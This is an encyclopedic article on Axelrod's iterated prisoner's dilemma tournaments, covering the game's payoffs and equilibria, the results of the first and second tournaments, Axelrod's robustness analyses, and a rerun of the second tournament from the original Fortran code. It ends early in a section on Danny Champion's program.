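# Axelrod's iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments and the strategy libraries built from them

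## The game, the strategies and the rules of a tournament

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two players play repeatedly, and each sees what the other did in earlier rounds. Around 1980, the American political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play the IPD against one another. A very simple program called Tit For Tat won, and won again when he repeated the contest with many more entrants. Researchers have since collected those programs and many later ones in open software libraries, most notably Axelrod-Python, so anyone can run a new strategy against the old ones.

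### One round

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. Police hold two accomplices in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a middling sentence, and if both stay silent, both get off lightly. Silence is cooperation (C) and confession is defection (D). Tournaments use points instead of years in prison, nearly always these:

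| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| A player who cooperates gets | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| A player who defects gets | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

Both players choose at the same moment. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) adds that the players cannot make binding promises, leave the game, change each other's payoffs or find out how the other has treated third parties. Each player can therefore base its choices only on the history between the two of them.

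Two conditions on the payoffs make this a prisoner's dilemma. The first is T > R > P > S. Because T > R, defecting against a cooperator scores more than cooperating (5 points instead of 3), and because P > S, the same is true against a defector (1 point instead of 0). Defection is therefore the better move whatever the other player does, which makes it the dominant move. But because R > P, two players who both defect get 1 point each when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

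The second condition, 2R > T + S, matters only when the game repeats. Two players could then take turns exploiting each other, with one getting 5 and the other 0 in each round. Each would average 2.5 per round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation. If T were 7, taking turns would earn each player an average of 3.5, and mutual cooperation would no longer be the best the pair could do together.

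### A known last round and an uncertain one

Suppose both players know that they will play exactly 200 rounds. Their choices in round 200 cannot affect later play, so the one-round argument applies and both defect. In round 199, both know that they will defect in round 200 whatever they do now, so they defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it leads to mutual defection in all 200 rounds.

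People don't play like this. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, they cooperated often, and the mathematician John Nash commented that players cannot be expected to reason backwards through so long a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) collects deeper objections. The backward argument requires each player to go on expecting defection in the next round even after a long run of cooperation, which the argument itself rules out. It is also fragile, because if a player thinks there is some chance that the other is playing Tit For Tat, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end.

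The simplest way out is to leave the end uncertain. Say that after every round the game goes on with probability *w*. A payoff of 1 in every round is then worth 1 + *w* + *w*² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − *w*). Now take an opponent who plays Grim, the strategy that cooperates until the other player defects once and defects for ever after. A player who always cooperates with Grim expects R/(1 − *w*). A player who defects at once gets T in that round and, from then on, can do no better than P per round, for a total of T + *w*P/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good when

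R/(1 − *w*) ≥ T + *w*P/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying through by 1 − *w* gives R ≥ T − *w*(T − P), and so

*w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Waiting a few rounds before defecting changes nothing, because the player faces the same comparison then. So if the game is at least as likely to continue as to stop, two Grim players are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by switching strategy alone.

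Tit For Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs a higher *w* to deter defection. An opponent can alternate between defecting and cooperating, and Axelrod shows that this does no better than steady cooperation only when *w* ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 here. At *w* = 0.9 the totals against Tit For Tat are 30 points for steady cooperation, 26.3 for alternating and 14 for constant defection. Axelrod's second tournament used a stopping chance of 0.00346 per round, so *w* was above 0.996, well above both thresholds.

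An uncertain end makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at any *w*, and so are a great many other patterns of play when *w* is high enough. No strategy is best against every opponent. The best reply to an opponent who always defects is to defect every time, while the best reply to Grim, with *w* above 1/2, is never to defect, and a player choosing its first move doesn't know which of the two it faces. This was Axelrod's reason for holding a tournament.

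### Strategies

A strategy is a rule that gives the next move, or the probability of each move, for every possible history of play. In a three-round game, a player can face 21 situations (one at the start, four after the first round and sixteen after the second), so there are 2²¹, or about two million, strategies that don't use chance. Most have no name or sensible description, and the ones people write down are short rules such as "cooperate until the opponent defects three times in a row, then defect for ever". That rule is close to the example in Axelrod-Python's *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*.

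In code, a strategy is a function that a tournament program calls once per round. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) lists the inputs to the Fortran functions of 1980 as the opponent's last move, the player's own last move, the round number, both running scores and a random number. Each function returned 0 for cooperate or 1 for defect. The working part of Tit For Tat is a single line that sets the output equal to the opponent's last move.

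Five strategies come up often. Always Cooperate and Always Defect ignore the history of play. Tit For Tat answers each defection with exactly one defection. Grim never cooperates again once the opponent has defected. Generous Tit For Tat behaves like Tit For Tat but randomly lets some defections go unpunished.

Generous strategies forgive some defections because of noise, a small fixed probability that an intended move gets flipped. When two Tit For Tat players meet and one move flips by accident, the other player retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they alternate defections until another accident. In a long enough match, their average score falls to 2.25 per round, the mean of the four payoffs, however rare the accidents are. Forgiving an occasional defection breaks the cycle.

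Too much forgiveness invites exploitation. A single defection against a cooperator gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). If the other player retaliates in the next round while the defector cooperates, the defector loses 3 points (0 instead of 3). If the other player forgives with probability *g*, the expected loss is 3(1 − *g*), which is at least as large as the gain when *g* is at most 1/3. Deterring constant defection only requires *g* to be at most 1/2. In a long game, the general limit is the smaller of the two, min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this formula but puts the forgiveness rate at 25 per cent for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which looks like a mistake. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, use 0.33.

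All five are memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. That round had one of four outcomes, so a first move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome, describe such a strategy completely. In the table, the strategy's own move comes first, so CD means that it cooperated and the opponent defected.

| Strategy | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
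|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always Defect | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit For Tat | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous Tit For Tat | C | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random | either | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Win-Stay Lose-Shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. The notation is useful because when two memory-one strategies play each other, the probability of moving from any outcome to any other is fixed, so a researcher can calculate their long-run scores without playing the match.

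Many strategies can't be described by four probabilities. Tit For Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, needs two rounds of memory. Grim can be described this way only if there is no noise. The Axelrod-Python version checks whether the opponent has ever defected, so it keeps defecting even if an accident produces a round of mutual cooperation, whereas the four-probability version would start cooperating again.

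### How a round robin runs

In a round-robin tournament every strategy plays every other one. The organiser decides whether each strategy also plays a copy of itself, how long a match lasts and how many times to repeat it. Axelrod's first tournament had 14 entries plus Random, which he added himself. These 15 programs made 105 different pairs, and each program also played a copy of itself, for a total of 120 matches. Each match lasted 200 rounds and he ran the whole tournament five times, which gives 120,000 rounds.

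Tournaments repeat each match because some strategies use random numbers, so one match between them is only a sample. Match length matters because of backward induction, and because a program that knows which move is last can defect on it without retaliation. In the second tournament, Axelrod did not tell entrants how long the matches would be. He drew five lengths in advance from the distribution implied by his stopping probability and used the same five (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds) for every pair.

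To rank the strategies, the organiser averages each strategy's points against each opponent over the repetitions, then averages those results over all opponents, including the strategy's own twin. In a 200-round match, a strategy can score from 0 to 1,000 points. Constant mutual cooperation earns each player 600, and constant mutual defection earns each 200. According to Axelrod-Python's *Access tournament results*, the library divides scores by the number of matches and rounds, and ranks strategies by their median score over the repetitions instead of the average. It counts matches won as a separate result.

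### Winning matches and scoring well

When Tit For Tat plays Always Defect for 200 rounds, it cooperates in round 1 and gets 0 points while Always Defect gets 5. Both defect in each of the remaining 199 rounds and get 1 point each time, so Tit For Tat loses 199 to 204.

Tit For Tat can never outscore its opponent. The scores move apart only in rounds where one player defects and the other cooperates, by five points each time. Tit For Tat answers each defection with one of its own a round later, so these gaps cancel out unless the opponent defects in the last round, when Tit For Tat has no chance to answer. Every opponent therefore either ties with it or beats it by exactly five points. Axelrod prints an example match against Joss, a variant that defects at random after 10 per cent of the opponent's cooperative moves. The two fell into mutual defection by move 26, and Joss won by 241 points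 to 236.

The five basic strategies play a round robin of 200-round matches without noise, in which each strategy also plays a copy of itself. The figures for Generous Tit For Tat against Always Defect are expected values.

| Strategy | vs Always Cooperate | vs Always Defect | vs Tit For Tat | vs Grim | vs Generous Tit For Tat | Average | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit For Tat | 600 | 199 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 520 | 0 |
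| Grim | 600 | 199 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 520 | 0 |
| Generous Tit For Tat | 600 | 133 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 507 | 0 |
| Always Cooperate | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 480 | 0 |
| Always Defect | 1,000 | 200 | 204 | 204 | 469 | 415 | 4 |

Always Defect beats every opponent but comes last. Tit For Tat shares first place without beating anyone, because it loses to Always Defect by only 5 points and scores 600 in nearly every other match. The ranking depends partly on the matches each strategy plays against its twin. Without them, Always Defect would average 469 and pass Always Cooperate, which would drop to 450. A different set of entrants could also reverse the order.

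People find it hard to ignore the other player's score. Axelrod had pairs of his students play for several dozen moves and told them to treat points as dollars and not to care how the other was doing. They compared scores anyway, and sooner or later one of them defected to get ahead. Axelrod instead judged play by whether another strategy could have scored more against the same opponent.

In larger fields too, a strategy can rank very differently on average score and on matches won. In a tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran in 2012 with 19 strategies, Generous Tit For Tat came second on average score and 18th on matches won, according to Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*. In the library's own much bigger tournament, Knight and colleagues found that extortionate strategies, which aim to keep their own score above the opponent's, did the opposite, winning many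 matches but ranking low on score. A few strategies did well on both measures, including Looker Up, which picks its moves from a table that a search algorithm had tuned and had the highest score in the field.

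## Axelrod's two tournaments and what he concluded

Axelrod held a tournament because existing research gave little advice on how to play well. Psychologists had run hundreds of experiments, but nearly all their subjects were new to the game. Studies of political and economic leaders together covered only a few dozen choices, and theorists usually changed the rules in ways that removed the dilemma. He wanted players who understood the game, so he asked game theorists to write programs to play it. He published the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) and those of a second, larger tournament in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). His 1984 book reworks both articles and includes the scores in an appendix.

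### The first tournament

Axelrod received fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, most of whom had published on game theory or the prisoner's dilemma. He had already sent them a description of a preliminary tournament he had run. Tit For Tat had come second there and first in a variant, and many entrants therefore tried to improve on it. They also knew that their programs would play against copies of themselves and against Random.

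The entrants knew that a match would last 200 rounds, although accounts differ on this. Knight and colleagues state it, and the scores confirm it. Two entries, one by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi and one by William Stein and Amnon Rapoport, each scored 596 against a copy of itself, which is 198 rounds of mutual cooperation at 3 points and two rounds of mutual defection at 1. Tit For Tat scored 595 against each of them, as it would against an opponent that cooperates for 198 rounds and then defects twice. Nobody could have timed those defections without knowing the length of the match.

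The table gives each entry's average over its fifteen opponents, and what it scored against three of them that mattered a good deal.

| Place | Entry | Average | vs Graaskamp | vs Downing | vs Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tit For Tat (Anatol Rapoport) | 504.5 | 597 | 597 | 441 |
| 2 | Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500.4 | 310 | 601 | 573 |
| 3 | Rudy Nydegger | 485.5 | 433 | 158 | 464 |
| 4 | Bernard Grofman | 481.9 | 376 | 309 | 507 |
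| 5 | Martin Shubik | 480.7 | 348 | 271 | 543 |
| 6 | Stein and Amnon Rapoport | 477.8 | 319 | 200 | 592 |
| 7 | Grim (James Friedman) | 473.4 | 307 | 207 | 598 |
| 8 | Morton Davis | 471.8 | 307 | 194 | 598 |
| 9 | James Graaskamp | 400.7 | 588 | 625 | 548 |
| 10 | Leslie Downing | 390.6 | 555 | 202 | 604 |
| 11 | Scott Feld | 327.6 | 274 | 704 | 467 |
| 12 | Johann Joss | 304.4 | 244 | 634 | 469 |
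| 13 | Gordon Tullock | 300.5 | 278 | 193 | 478 |
| 14 | Name withheld | 282.2 | 187 | 133 | 526 |
| 15 | Random | 276.3 | 189 | 102 | 450 |

The top eight entries were the only nice ones, if that includes the two that waited until the last two rounds to defect. The 71-point gap between eighth and ninth place is the widest in the table, and it comes from the matches the nice entries played among themselves. Each nice entry scored about 600 points per match against the other seven and its own twin, which made up eight of its fifteen opponents. Entries that defected first scored far less against the eight nice entries. Joss, the Tit For Tat variant that occasionally defects at random, averaged 262 against them.

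Axelrod's explanation is that most entrants didn't think far enough ahead. Defecting against a cooperator always gains points in that round, and many entrants also saw that the opponent might retaliate. But they missed that their own program would then retaliate in turn, so a single defection could echo back and forth for the rest of the match. This is how Joss and Tit For Tat ended up in constant mutual defection.

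The nice entries all scored about 600 against one another, so their order depended on how they did against the other seven programs. Axelrod found that two of those seven largely determined the order. The more important was Leslie Downing's, which kept running estimates of two probabilities: *a*, that the opponent cooperates after the program has cooperated, and *b*, that the opponent cooperates after the program has defected. With the tournament's payoffs, steady cooperation earns an expected 3*a* points a round and steady defection 1 + 4*b*. The program started with both estimates at one half, which gives 1.5 points for cooperation and 3 for defection, so it opened every match with two defections.

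Tit For Tat answered the first defection in round 2. This lowered the program's estimate of *b* enough that it switched to cooperation, and both players finished on 597. Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry did about as well, while the other six nice entries scored between 158 and 309. The results against James Graaskamp's entry were similar. Tit For Tat again scored 597, and none of the other nice entries scored more than 433.

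Tit For Tat finished 31 points ahead of Grim on average, but it would have finished behind Grim without Graaskamp's and Downing's programs, which came ninth and tenth. It scored 680 more points than Grim against those two programs combined, and 287 fewer against Random and the anonymous entry combined. Tit For Tat did worse against Random than any other program did. Grim stops cooperating after Random's first defection, whereas Tit For Tat keeps cooperating after each of Random's cooperative moves.

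### Programs that would have won

Axelrod also tested some programs that nobody had entered by running them against the same fifteen, and three of them beat Tit For Tat's 504 points. One was Tit For Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row and would have averaged 532. Axelrod had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample of the format, so any of them could have won by submitting it. Another was Look Ahead, which borrowed its method from chess programs. It had won the preliminary tournament and would have averaged 520.

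The best of the three was Downing's program with a different starting guess. If it had begun by assuming that opponents would respond to how it treated them, it would have cooperated at the start and averaged 542 points, finishing first instead of tenth. Axelrod concluded that even expert strategists had been "too competitive for their own good". They defected without provocation, forgave too little and expected too little of their opponents.

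The first tournament did not show that Tit For Tat was the best strategy even for its own field. The result is also hard to check because no source code survives. Axelrod-Python's *Running Axelrod's First Tournament* describes a version rebuilt from the printed descriptions, some of which are ambiguous. In the rebuilt version, the top six strategies score about the same, and the library's documentation suggests that Axelrod may not have run enough repetitions to separate them. In the original tournament, first and second place were only four points apart.

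### The second tournament

For the second tournament, Axelrod advertised in magazines for users of small computers and invited the first entrants back. He received 62 entries from six countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand), and the entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. Some accounts give the number of entries as 63 because they include Random. All the entrants had the full analysis of the first tournament, including the programs that would have won it, and knew that the others had it too. Entrants could submit a program written by someone else, but only Anatol Rapoport, who had entered Tit For Tat in the first tournament, submitted Tit For Tat to the second.

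This time the entrants did not know when a match would end. Axelrod set a stopping probability that gives a median match length of 200 rounds and a mean of about 289, but the five lengths he drew averaged only 151. (The article lists only four of them, and a note in the book gives the fifth, 156.) Constant mutual cooperation therefore earned an average of 453 points per match, and constant mutual defection 151.

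Tit For Tat won again. The table shows the top three entries, the bottom two, and the others Axelrod discusses in his analysis. Its last two columns give the scores against Tester and Tranquilizer, two programs that tested how much defection an opponent would tolerate.

| Place | Entry | Nice? | Average | vs Tester | vs Tranquilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tit For Tat (Anatol Rapoport) | yes | 434.7 | 452 | 446 |
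| 2 | Danny Champion | yes | 433.9 | 440 | 444 |
| 3 | Otto Borufsen | yes | 431.8 | 452 | 439 |
| 8 | Paul Harrington | no | 425.5 | 451 | 444 |
| 24 | Tit For Two Tats (John Maynard Smith) | yes | 407.8 | 227 | 390 |
| 27 | Tranquilizer (Craig Feathers) | no | 405.9 | 446 | 432 |
| 38 | Revised Downing (Stanley Quayle) | yes | 397.7 | 227 | 361 |
| 40 | Revised Downing (Leslie Downing) | yes | 397.1 | 227 | 373 |
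| 46 | Tester (David Gladstein) | no | 390.9 | 451 | 446 |
| 49 | Robert Leyland | no | 385.0 | 449 | 345 |
| 52 | James Friedman | yes | 380.5 | 158 | 241 |
| 62 | Random | no | 237.2 | 338 | 356 |
| 63 | Roger Hotz | no | 220.5 | 193 | 192 |

Tit For Tat won by less than one point, and when Knight and colleagues replayed the tournament 25,000 times, it won about 63 per cent of the time. The broader finding that nice strategies tended to do well is much firmer. Of the 62 entries, 39 were nice, including all but one of the top fifteen. James Friedman's was the only nice entry in the bottom fifteen. The correlation between being nice and scoring well was 0.58. Professors did no better than hobbyists, and long programs did no better or worse than short ones.

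### What happened to forgiving entries and their exploiters

Some entrants concluded from the first tournament that they should be nice and forgiving, while others reasoned that if everybody else was nice and forgiving, they could exploit that to gain points.

Tester was the clearest example of the second idea. It defects in round 1. If the opponent ever defects, Tester responds by cooperating and then plays Tit For Tat for the rest of the match. Otherwise, it cooperates in rounds 2 and 3 and then defects every other round. When Tester meets Tit For Tat, both score almost as much as they would if both always cooperated. Compared with that, Tit For Tat loses 3 points in round 1, gains 2 in round 2 and cooperates from then on, for a total of 452.

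Tit For Two Tats never retaliates against Tester, because Tester never defects twice in a row. Tit For Two Tats collects 0 and 3 points in alternate rounds and finishes with about 227, while Tester gets more than 600. Tit For Two Tats would have won the first tournament, but when the biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, it came 24th.

Revised Downing fared worse. Downing and one other person entered it, and eleven-year-old Steve Newman entered a modified version, which came 42nd. Against Tester, all three scored 227 points, the same as Tit For Two Tats, so they must have cooperated throughout. Axelrod explains that they calculated that Tester was cooperating a little over half the time and that they should keep cooperating. In the terms used above, *a* was slightly above one half, so cooperation was worth a little over 1.5 points a round. Because they never defected, they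 never learned that *b* was much better than their optimistic first guess about how defection would go.

Tester would have responded to a defection by settling into cooperation, so a single early defection would have been worth far more to these programs than their formula could show. The formula treats the opponent's habits as fixed.

Tranquilizer, a subtler strategy, cooperates for the first dozen or two dozen rounds if the opponent does, then tries an unprovoked defection, and defects more often if the opponent doesn't retaliate. As long as it averages at least 2.25 points a round, it never defects twice in a row or more than a quarter of the time.

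Neither program did well. Tranquilizer came 27th and Tester 46th, and each outscored Tit For Tat against fewer than a third of the field. They gained points against easygoing opponents but lost more against those that retaliated. The most successful exploitative program was Paul Harrington's, a version of Tit For Tat that defects in round 37 and then with increasing probability, but stops the random defections if the opponent immediately retaliates against one.

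### Whether another field would have changed the winner

Any result of this kind depends on who happened to enter, and Axelrod tried to find out how much. His first step was to simplify the 63 × 63 table of scores. Using stepwise regression, which adds predictors one at a time, he found that a program's scores against just five opponents predict its average against everyone:

predicted average = 120.0 + 0.202 *S*₆ + 0.198 *S*₃₀ + 0.110 *S*₃₅ + 0.072 *S*₄₆ + 0.086 *S*₂₇

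Here *S*₆ is the program's score against the entry that came sixth, and so on. The five entries are Graaskamp and Katzen's (6th), Revised State Transition (30th), Ruler (35th), Tester (46th) and Tranquilizer (27th). Tit For Tat scored 453 against each of the first three, 452 against Tester and 446 against Tranquilizer. From these scores the formula gives an average of about 422, while its true average was 434.7.

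The predicted and actual averages have a correlation of 0.979, so the five scores account for 96 per cent of the variance (*r*² = 0.96). Knight and colleagues report 0.979 as the R², but in Axelrod's book it is *r*.

The regression gives the sixth-placed entry a weight of 0.202, nearly thirteen times the 1/63 (0.016) it would have in a plain average of 63 scores, because many other programs gave their opponents similar scores. Each of the five represents a group of programs that Axelrod calls its constituency. Tester and Tranquilizer mattered so much because they were the only two of the five that could separate one nice program from another. The other three, Graaskamp and Katzen's entry, Revised State Transition and Ruler, were all nice, so every nice program scored exactly 453 against each of them.

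Axelrod then asked what would have happened if one constituency had been five times as large, taking each of the five in turn. A program's new score is its old score plus 4*cs*, where *c* is the weight of the constituency's representative and *s* is the program's score against that representative. A sixth version makes the residual, the part of each score that the regression misses, five times as large. The scores in these six hypothetical tournaments correlate with the real ones at 0.82 to 0.96, and Tit For Tat wins five of the six.

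Tit For Tat loses when Revised State Transition's constituency grows. Robert Leyland's program, which placed 49th in the real tournament, cooperates early and then tests how often it can defect without retaliation. It scored about 90 points more than Tit For Tat against Revised State Transition. Multiplying that by 4 × 0.198 gives 71 extra points, more than the 50 by which it had trailed Tit For Tat.

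Axelrod calls the five wins very strong evidence of robustness, but the margins were small. By his formula and scores, Tit For Tat's lead in those wins never exceeds about three points. Like Tit For Tat, Champion's program scored 453 against the sixth-placed entry and against Ruler, so enlarging either constituency leaves it 0.85 of a point behind. Enlarging the residuals cuts the deficit to about half a point. The exercise supports the claim that programs like Tit For Tat stay near the top when the mix of entries changes, but it can't show how they would do against kinds of program that nobody entered.

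The third analysis imagines a long series of tournaments in which people copy what worked. Axelrod borrowed the idea from evolutionary biology, with a program's score standing for its number of offspring. Every program starts with an equal share of the population. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of program *i* in the current generation and *V*ᵢⱼ its score against program *j*. Its average score depends on whom it is likely to meet:

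*s*ᵢ = *p*₁*V*ᵢ₁ + *p*₂*V*ᵢ₂ + … + *p*₆₃*V*ᵢ₆₃

and its share in the next generation is

*p*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / (*p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*₆₃*s*₆₃).

A program's share of the population grows if it scores above the population's average and shrinks if it scores below. For example, if the five basic strategies from the small round robin of 200-round matches each start with 20 per cent, the share of Always Defect, which had the lowest average there, falls to 17.0 per cent in the next generation and 14.0 per cent in the one after.

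Among the 63 programs, the eleven lowest-ranked fell to half their starting share within five generations, and the bottom third had almost vanished by the fiftieth. Harrington's program grew alongside the leading nice programs for about two hundred generations, until the weak programs it had been exploiting died out. It was extinct by generation 1,000. Tit For Tat led from start to finish and was still growing faster than any other program at the end.

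The simulation is a better test than the original ranking in one way, because a program can't keep scoring points from weak opponents once their shares have shrunk. But when only nice programs are left, they all score 453 against one another and the shares stop changing, so a nice program's final share depends on how well it did against the other programs before they died out. Adding 10 points to every payoff would leave the game strategically the same but make the shares change much more slowly. The simulation also introduces no new programs. Axelrod later used a genetic algorithm to generate them in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1987).

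### The advice and the evidence for it

In his book, Axelrod credits Tit For Tat's success to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. He advises players not to be envious, not to be the first to defect, to reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever. He suggests that this advice might also serve national leaders. The evidence is considerably stronger for some of these claims than for others.

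Niceness has the most support. It separated the top eight programs from the rest in the first tournament and was associated with high scores in the second, and what happened to Harrington's program suggests that the one successful exception would not have lasted. Axelrod himself notes that defecting at once scores higher if the game is likely to end soon, and that being nice loses points if nobody else will ever cooperate.

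He adds that very few cooperative partners are enough to change the second case. At *w* = 0.9, two players who always defect can each expect 10 points from a game. Tit For Tat expects 9 against such a player and 30 against another Tit For Tat. If a fraction *p* of its games are against other Tit For Tat players, it does better than the defectors when 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 10, which means *p* above 1/21, or just under 5 per cent.

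The evidence for retaliation is that Tit For Two Tats and Revised Downing scored 225 fewer points against Tester than Tit For Tat did. There is also a theoretical argument. If a nice strategy ignored a defection in some round, a player who defected only in that round would gain 2 points and lose nothing in later rounds, and so would do better against the strategy than the strategy does against itself.

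The two tournaments gave conflicting evidence about how forgiving a program should be. A program more forgiving than Tit For Tat would have won the first, but it came 24th in the second. The evidence against never forgiving is stronger. Grim came seventh of fifteen in the first tournament, and Friedman's entry to the second came 52nd of 63, with only 158 points against Tester, barely more than constant mutual defection earns. Axelrod concludes that the right amount of forgiveness depends on the other strategies present. He thinks answering each defection with about one defection will do well in most settings, but admits that he can't say whether this is the best balance, because nobody entered programs with slightly different ones.

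The advice against envy follows mostly from Axelrod's choice to rank programs by average score rather than by matches won. In 1981 Roy Behr recalculated the results of the first tournament by how far each program outscored its opponents. Axelrod replied that some players do care about this, but that the game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma. One side's gain is then the other's loss, and Always Defect is the best strategy however long the game lasts. In the tournaments, trying to get ahead usually lowered a program's own score, as it did for Joss, Tester and Tranquilizer.

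Axelrod's advice to be clear, and not too clever, has the least support. He argues that an opponent who understands what Tit For Tat is doing can see that cooperation is the best reply, while a program too complicated to read looks random and gives others no reason to cooperate. Downing's program fits this argument, since it learned to cooperate with Tit For Tat within three rounds. But program length had no bearing on success in either tournament, and two of the three programs that would have won the first one, Look Ahead and Revised Downing, were cleverer than Tit For Tat. Axelrod also grants that other entrants expected to meet Tit For Tat and designed their programs to do well with it. An equally clear but less famous strategy would not have had that help.

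## The second tournament run again from the original code

The scores Axelrod published for his second tournament come from a single run, and the random numbers used in it are unknown. Knight and colleagues reran the tournament 25,000 times with the entrants' own programs, then changed which strategies competed to see how much that affected the result. They released their paper as a preprint in October 2025, and Knight's list of publications gives no journal for it.

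### What survives

When Vincent Knight started the Axelrod-Python library in 2015, he emailed Axelrod to ask whether any of the source code still existed. In *A new preprint*, a blog post about the work, Knight quotes the reply: "I don't have the first round. But the second round is on-line."

Only Axelrod's published report survives from the first tournament. All 63 programs from the second are in one Fortran file on a University of Michigan website, but the code that ran the final tournament is missing. The surviving file comes from a later project and belongs to the materials for a chapter on noise (University of Michigan Center for the Study of Complex Systems, *Coping With Noise*, 1996). *TourExec-Doc* (Axelrod, 1996) describes it as a program that runs the 63 rules with an adjustable amount of noise.

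Axelrod had also edited the programs in 1993 to suit a different compiler. That compiler did not preserve a function's last output between calls, so he passed each function its own previous move as an extra input and added a first line setting the output to that move. In one program, K39, he rearranged a condition that the compiler was processing out of order, which he notes did not change the algorithm. Comments in the Tit For Tat function show that he typed it in March 1979 and replaced its contents in July 1993. The "original" functions that Knight and colleagues run without modification are therefore programs from 1979 as Axelrod left them in the 1990s.

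### Calling Fortran from Python

Knight and colleagues stripped the web formatting from the file, made the few changes that modern compilers require and put each strategy in its own file. They then compiled everything into a shared library, a file of machine code that other programs can call. A small Python package, axelrod_fortran, makes each Fortran function look like an ordinary Axelrod-Python player.

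In every round, Axelrod-Python updates the match history, works out the function's six inputs from it, calls the function, and passes the resulting 0 or 1 back as a move. Round 1 has no previous move, so the package enters cooperation as the previous move for both players. Tit For Tat's single working line therefore needs no special case for its first move.

Many of the functions keep running counts in memory between calls, so when a program played against itself, the two players would overwrite each other's counts. Since 2018 the package has made a separate copy of the compiled library for each such player, according to the changelog in Axelrod-Python's *axelrod fortran* (2020).

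Rewriting the 63 programs in Python would have been simpler, but the authors wanted to avoid introducing mistakes, and for several programs the Fortran code is the only description left. The risk was real, judging by a proposal in Ecosyste.ms' *Axelrod-Python/axelrod-fortran issues and pull requests* titled "Add a test that implemented strategies agree. (Spoiler: they don't)". The same list has an open report that the package does not work with Python 3.10, so the revived code will also need upkeep.

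One match length also had to be reconstructed, because Axelrod's article lists only four of the five. The five matches averaged 151 rounds, or 755 in total, and the four listed lengths add up to 599. The fifth match was therefore 156 rounds long, which is also the figure in the note to his book.

### The results of 25,000 runs

Each of the 25,000 runs repeated the whole tournament, with the same five match lengths for every pair. The table shows the top ten programs from 1980.

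| Program | Rank in 1980 | Rank in the rerun | Average score per round | Share of runs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit For Tat | 1 | 1 | 2.878 | 63.19% |
| Champion | 2 | 12 | 2.791 | 0 |
| Borufsen | 3 | 2 | 2.861 | 31.36% |
| Cave | 4 | 4 | 2.826 | 0 |
| Adams | 5 | 3 | 2.826 | 0.38% |
| Graaskamp and Katzen | 6 | 9 | 2.810 | 1.03% |
| Weiner | 7 | 8 | 2.811 | 0 |
| Harrington | 8 | 5 | 2.826 | 2.26% |
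| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 9 | 7 | 2.812 | 0 |
| Kluepfel | 10 | 6 | 2.817 | 0.79% |

Tit For Tat is still the best program in this field on average, but another program won more than a third of the runs, usually Otto Borufsen's. If Axelrod's random numbers had come out differently, a more complicated program that few people have heard of could easily have won the second tournament. Harrington's and Kluepfel's programs occasionally won because their scores varied a lot from run to run and sometimes reached 2.9.

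The leading programs scored almost the same in the rerun as in 1980. Tit For Tat averaged 2.879 points a round in 1980 (434.7 points over 151 rounds) and 2.878 in the rerun. Borufsen's program averaged 2.860 (431.8 points) and then 2.861. Of the 63 programs, 40 changed rank, mostly by one to three places. The same programs made up the top fifteen, and Roger Hotz's again came last.

Knight's earlier slides, *Reproducing Research on Cooperation*, give the average gap between a program's old and new rank as 1.49 places when programs also play copies of themselves and 1.94 places when they don't. The smaller gap fits Axelrod's statement that he included matches between copies.

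The regression on five representative opponents also held up. Refitted to the new scores, it has an R² of 0.957, practically the same as in 1980. Knight and colleagues removed predictors one at a time and found that using more than five adds little, which supports Axelrod's choice.

The rerun recorded every move, so it also shows how often the programs cooperated. On average, they cooperated in 75 per cent of rounds, and only those in the bottom 14 per cent of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. The top programs almost always cooperated with one another. Knight and colleagues attribute this to the entrants knowing that Tit For Tat had won the first tournament.

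### Champion's counter

Only two programs moved by ten places. Tester rose from 46th to 36th, and Danny Champion's entry fell from 2nd to 12th. Champion's drop is the main reason Knight describes the project as a failure to replicate the tournament exactly.

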